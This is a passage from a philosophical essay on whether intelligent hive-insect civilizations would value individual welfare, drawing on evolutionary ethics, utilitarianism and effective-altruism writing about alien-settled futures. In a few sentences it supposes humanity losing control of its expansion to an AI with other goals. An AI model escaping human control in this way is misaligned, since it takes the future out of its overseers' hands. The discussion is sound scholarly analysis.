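Economic experiments show similar variation in fairness. In one game, a player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a second player, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2005 that average offers across 15 small-scale societies ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half.

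This is compatible with the near-unanimous approval of cooperative behaviour that Curry and colleagues found in 60 societies, because people everywhere can praise helping relatives and still disagree about who counts as a relative and how much help they deserve. Levy and Levy add that very general rules may not need an evolutionary explanation. Intelligent people would work out that they should not harm others indiscriminately, just as they would work out that they should cover their heads in strong sun. Intelligent termites might reach the same rule about harm, so on this explanation we would expect some agreement between species.

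The objection is stronger against Street's forecast than Mogensen's, because Mogensen already gives culture a large role. He thinks moral norms evolved through genes and culture together, as groups with more cooperative norms outcompeted others. He assumes that emotional tendencies are inherited, but not that selection produced each belief.

If culture mostly determined values, humans and intelligent termites would probably still disagree about some moral questions, as human societies do. But nobody could predict those disagreements just from knowing that the termites' ancestors lived in colonies. Termites would have many moralities, and some might be closer to certain human moralities than to one another. Their bodies and life cycle would still affect which matters needed rules. A society with one queen, for example, needs to decide who succeeds her. Such rules might only apply principles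 that humans share to different circumstances, which is the kind of difference Cobbe was willing to accept.

Culture might also bring the species' values closer together over time. Levy and Levy cite the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that people who are good at learning truths tend to gain influence and can then spread those truths. If that works for moral truths, separate civilizations might slowly converge on them, as they presumably would in physics. But a society can keep slaves for centuries without any failure comparable to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers got the physics wrong. Levy and Levy say only that the question deserves more study.

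Inherited motives could still affect how hard each norm was to maintain. Many human societies forbid officials to hire their relatives but need laws, audits and newspapers to enforce the ban, because people keep wanting to help their families. A termite society might be persuaded by argument to adopt personal rights, then have to teach them again to every generation.

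## Whether such minds would care about individual welfare

A termite society without personal rights could still treat its members well. Wilson's termite speaker rejects such rights, and Street's social insects care little about their own survival, but neither writer describes how these creatures would respond to a nestmate in pain. "No concern for individuals" can mean at least four things, and a species might fit only one of them.

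### Four kinds of indifference

If a worker in an intelligent colony were in constant pain and would never work again, how a nestmate treated her would depend on what the nestmate believed.

| What the nestmate believes | How she might treat the worker |
|---|---|
| My own survival matters little | Risk her life to help |
| Others matter only for their use to the colony | Leave her to die |
| Suffering is bad, but one member may suffer whenever others gain more | Relieve her pain, unless the same effort would do more good elsewhere |
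| Suffering does not count at all | Ignore her pain, but perhaps keep her alive out of respect for her age |

A nestmate could be willing to die for the colony and still care about the welfare of individuals. Firefighters risk their lives for strangers because they think the strangers' lives matter. A tyrant, by contrast, may cling to his own life while using everyone else as a tool. The self-sacrifice of bees and termites is therefore weak evidence about whether their intelligent descendants would care about a nestmate's suffering.

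Reflection could still change a worker's beliefs about what matters. If she values her life only as a means of helping her nestmates, she might notice that they think the same about theirs. If no member's life matters for its own sake, the purpose of all this helping is unclear. She could decide that the colony matters in itself and its members are only tools, or that her nestmates' lives matter for their own sake and hers must too, because she is no different from them.

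### Ten injured workers or twelve new ones

Suppose a colony can either save ten injured workers or spend the same effort raising twelve new ones. Workers live to 60 and spend their first 20 years learning. The injured are 30 years old and would recover fully.

A mind that put the colony first would compare how much work each group could do. The ten injured workers have 300 years of work left between them, while the twelve new ones would eventually do 480. The mind would raise the new ones, unless the colony needed trained workers within the next 20 years.

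A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, including that of individuals who would not otherwise exist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, adopt this view for much of their argument. The ten injured workers would live 300 more years in total, and the twelve new ones 720. If every year of life is equally good, the utilitarian would also raise the twelve, unless the pain of the dying and the grief of their friends outweighed the difference. She would even raise six new workers, who would live 360 years in total, rather than save the ten. Utilitarians who count only the welfare of those who already exist would save the ten.

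Someone who holds that each person has a separate claim would save the ten injured workers too, because each of them can object to being left to die. If the colony never raises the twelve, nobody exists who could complain of missing out on life.

| Version of the example | Colony-first mind | Total utilitarian | Believer in separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Raise twelve | Raise twelve | Save ten |
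| New workers would be productive but miserable | Raise twelve | Save ten | Save ten |
| Injured workers would live happily but never work again | Raise twelve | Raise twelve | Save ten |
| Only one worker is injured | Raise twelve | Raise twelve | Save one |

A mind that puts its colony first would disagree with a utilitarian only when individuals' usefulness to the colony doesn't match how well they live. A human visitor who saw a colony leave its injured to die could not conclude that its members didn't care about welfare, because some human philosophers would have made the same choice out of concern for welfare.

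### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians make choices for a whole society in a way that suits a single person's choices about their own life. Someone may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the person who suffers also benefits. But when a society makes one member suffer so that others can gain more, that member may get nothing in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

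Utilitarians accept that people are distinct, but reply that refusing such trades can mean letting many people suffer to spare one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's identity over time is less deep than most people assume. If he was right, the boundaries between lives may matter less than Rawls thought.

A worker in a colony does not feel her sister's gain, even if the two are clones. Rawls's objection to treating a society as one person therefore applies to a colony as much as to a human society, unless the colony's members have merged into one mind. Descendants of hive insects might still find it natural to treat the colony as one person, since under Hamilton's rule a sister's gain can make up for a worker's loss. Humans disagree about Rawls's objection despite their shared ancestry, and intelligent termites might too.

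### Why hive descendants might be indifferent

A colony that can easily replace its workers loses little when one dies, and a worker that would never have bred has no future offspring to lose. In such a colony, selection would do little to favour attachment to particular nestmates, and it might favour workers that quickly moved on to the next task after a nestmate died.

Shared reproductive interests could also remove one of the reasons humans protect individuals. Many human rights protect people from others who would gain by robbing, enslaving or killing them. If no member of a colony could gain at another's expense, the colony might never develop the idea of a right. Its members might still care a great deal about one another, as close families may even though they seldom draw up contracts. But few colonies are so harmonious. Even clonal raider ants police one another, and their intelligent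 descendants might well want protection from each other.

Humans already think of some animals as replaceable. Peter Singer argued in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that painlessly killing an animal with no sense of its own future might be no loss overall if an equally happy one took its place. He did not extend this to self-aware beings, because a replacement cannot fulfil their hopes for their own future. Someone could therefore think that today's honeybees are replaceable and still think it wrong to replace an intelligent bee who had plans for next year.

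### Why they might care

Members of an intelligent species would probably take a lot of energy and time to raise. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the human brain's share of the body's energy needs peaks in early childhood at about 43 percent. Skills take even longer to develop than brains. In a 2020 study of hunters at 40 sites around the world, Jeremy Koster and colleagues found that skill typically peaked between the ages of 30 and 35. A colony that lost an experienced engineer might wait decades for another. Matabele ants, which replace workers much more slowly than honeybees do, already carry their injured home.

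Learning also makes individuals differ, even if they are clones. A worker might be the only one who knows how to repair a particular dam or remembers how the colony survived the last drought, and her nestmates would then need to tell her apart from the others. Some insects can already recognise individuals. Elizabeth Tibbetts reported in 2002 that paper wasps of the species *Polistes fuscatus* do so by their facial markings. But recognising a nestmate doesn't require caring about her, and these wasps may mainly need to remember who outranks whom.

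When workers are hard to replace or have rare skills, a colony has reason to protect the useful ones, but not a worker who will never work again. Selection could still produce a motive to help her. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that human altruism evolved as a shortcut. Our ancestors often could not tell whether helping someone would spread their own genes, but it frequently did, so people who felt good about helping had an advantage. An intelligent worker might likewise be unable to tell whether an injured nestmate would recover. If selection favoured a general urge to help, she would sometimes feel it for nestmates who could never contribute to the colony again.

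The shortcut might become less useful as a species became better at planning. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the worry that selection would then favour agents who helped others only when it benefited themselves. They cite a reply by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that selection would favour patience rather than selfishness. A patient altruist can gather power and resources now and use them to help others later, so she need not lose to a selfish rival. If this is right, a hive civilization might still care about its injured members even after it could calculate exactly how useful each of them was.

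An individual in pain has a reason to object to how she is treated, whether or not she is useful to anyone. An intelligent worker who felt pain would usually want it to stop, and could understand why an injured nestmate wanted the same. She could understand this without caring, as a torturer does. But a species with no regard for suffering would have to treat as irrelevant something that each of its members minded when she felt it herself.

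Hive life might have changed when pain is felt. A termite that bursts to defend its nest would be a worse defender if pain held it back, so selection might dull pain in workers about to sacrifice themselves. But for most of its life a worker has to keep its body working, and pain would help it do so. Intelligent descendants of such workers might therefore be calm about dying in battle and still hate the pain of everyday injuries and illness.

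### Insiders and outsiders

A species could give full weight to the suffering of every colony member and none to anyone else's. In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated competing groups of early humans and found that willingness to make sacrifices for one's group and hostility towards other groups could spread together, although neither would have spread alone. They modelled humans, but many insect colonies also compete as groups. If a species became devoted to its colony members through war between colonies, that devotion might be a poor sign of how it would treat strangers.

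In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines an extreme case in which humans travelling through space meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but offer to trade because the humans are too powerful. The humans expect the queen to respect other beings with feelings because she has feelings too. The drones reply that such respect is a human peculiarity. Like Yudkowsky's story of the Babyeaters, the parable shows only that such a mind is conceivable.

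Christiano objected in the comments that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that he saw no convincing reason to think such concern extremely rare. Soares summarised the objection as saying that, because humans are the only known case and they do care, one might start with a probability of about 50 percent that another mind would too, and that allowing for the accidents of human history might lower this to 10 percent but not to 0.1 percent. They were arguing mainly about AI, but the reasoning also bears on other species. Even slight concern could matter a great deal, because a powerful civilization might be able to spare a weak one while giving up almost nothing.

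An Ant Queen might keep every agreement with a powerful human civilization and still destroy a planet of primitive animals that had nothing to trade. Humans mostly care about individuals, but they treat many of the animals they kill for food almost as badly.

### What an alien-settled universe might be worth

Some writers on the long-term future ask how much it would matter if another species settled space instead of humans. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If humans went extinct and another species settled the same planets, the long-term loss would be only the difference in value between that future and the human one.

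Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main concern is reducing suffering, thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization because they are much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth (*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, 2011). He attributes human empathy partly to parental impulses and partly to trade. The experiments on rodents and primates give some support to the role of parental care. But the average animal is a poor stand-in for the average civilization, and Tomasik acknowledges that any technologically advanced species might need some of the same traits.

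Tomasik also shows that human settlement could increase expected suffering even if humans had better values than aliens. Suppose human settlement would cause half a unit of suffering and alien settlement one unit. If humans stayed home and aliens came instead with probability P, the expected suffering would be P units, so human settlement would be better only if P exceeded 0.5. But humans might lose control of their expansion, for example to an AI with other goals, which Tomasik supposes would be as bad as alien settlement. If the chance of that is 50 percent, expected suffering from human settlement rises to 0.75 units, and P must exceed 0.75. He thinks a probability that high is hard to justify.

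Soares (2022) is more optimistic about aliens but still prefers humans. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, he guesses that a universe run by a random alien species would be much better than an empty one, but would lose most of the value that even humans without advanced AI could have achieved. He calls his numbers rough and unstable. They include odds of only one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species have feelings at all, assuming he isn't hugely mistaken about consciousness. If a species had no feelings, its members could not suffer, so its indifference to them would not leave any pain unrelieved.

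In part of his argument, Soares traces the breadth of human concern to three conditions in our evolutionary history. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families, they were not clever enough to calculate what each act of kindness would gain them, and they became powerful before selection had time to narrow their concern again. Soares does not work out what this implies for hive insects. Members of a colony depend mostly on relatives, so the first condition suggests that their descendants might not care about anyone outside the colony. The other two conditions could apply to them as easily as to us.

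Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly assume that aliens would do worse than humans. They write that we can only guess whether another civilization would be more compassionate than ours. But they think our considered preferences probably depend on human culture and the human brain, so humans are more likely to satisfy them. Several early readers disagreed and expected that their own considered preferences would not depend on anything specifically human.

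Brauner and Grosse-Holz build the assumption into a mathematical model. They multiply the ratio of good to bad in a human-settled future by a number r, between 0 and 1, to get the ratio in an alien-settled one. Suppose human settlement would produce 60 units of good and 40 of bad, a ratio of 1.5. If aliens produced the same total and r were 0.8, their ratio would be 1.2, or about 55 units of good and 45 of bad. If r were 0.5, they would produce about 43 units of good and 57 of bad, and an empty universe would be better. Nobody knows r, and because it cannot exceed 1, aliens in the model cannot achieve a better ratio than humans.

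Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention hive ancestry only in a footnote. They suggest that humans might coordinate less well than intelligent ants and so be more likely to create an uncontrolled AI, which might be even worse than an ant civilization. They don't put much weight on this, but Soares similarly guesses that a hive mind would find it easier to make AI safe because it would not need to rush.

Other writers start by assuming that alien civilizations would be similar to ours. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Riché (2025) proposes that other civilizations would create about as much value as humans from the same resources. Riché quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably hold this view and also put the chance that aliens would settle our region at 90 percent. Riché also quotes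 Maxwell Tabarrok, who argued in 2022 that if we find that life is common, people with broad moral concern should focus less on protecting humanity from extinction. Tabarrok's argument works only if the species that replaced us would produce a future of roughly comparable worth.

Riché's main reason is that we know too little to expect a difference in either direction. That could justify giving two futures the same expected value, but the futures could still turn out differently. Our ignorance is also not quite symmetrical, because we know that humans share at least some of our values. Riché lists this objection and quotes Lukas Finnveden, who was unsure how much it should count because intelligent species might converge on similar goals.

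A later post in the series, *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, offers a more substantial argument, though it presents only the case for similarity. Riché describes a series of contests between kinds of life, planets, species, regions, countries, companies and finally individuals, whose few winners would determine what a spacefaring civilization became. If similar traits win these contests everywhere, the winners might have similar values despite different ancestors. Any large society also has to stop members from enjoying shared benefits without contributing, and ensure that those who act for others do so honestly. But a colony-first civilization could solve both problems without valuing any member for her own sake. Riché also expects, based on human history, that successful countries will have economic freedom, but workers devoted to their colony might not need personal rewards to work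 hard.

The Alignment Forum's short entry on alien values makes the opposite assumption. It says aliens will "in all probability" have alien values but gives no evolutionary argument for this. Riché also quotes a more cautious 2021 discussion by Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that if impartial concern for others grew out of cooperation and rational reflection, intelligent aliens might care about suffering as much as humans do. If it instead depended on accidents of particular cultures, there would be less reason to expect it, even from future humans.

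Most of these estimates concern how well an alien future would match human values, not how well individuals would live in it. A colony-first civilization might keep its workers comfortable because comfortable workers do more, and it might have no use for farm animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. If humans took factory farming to other planets, their future could contain more suffering than one settled by descendants of termites with no concept of individual rights.
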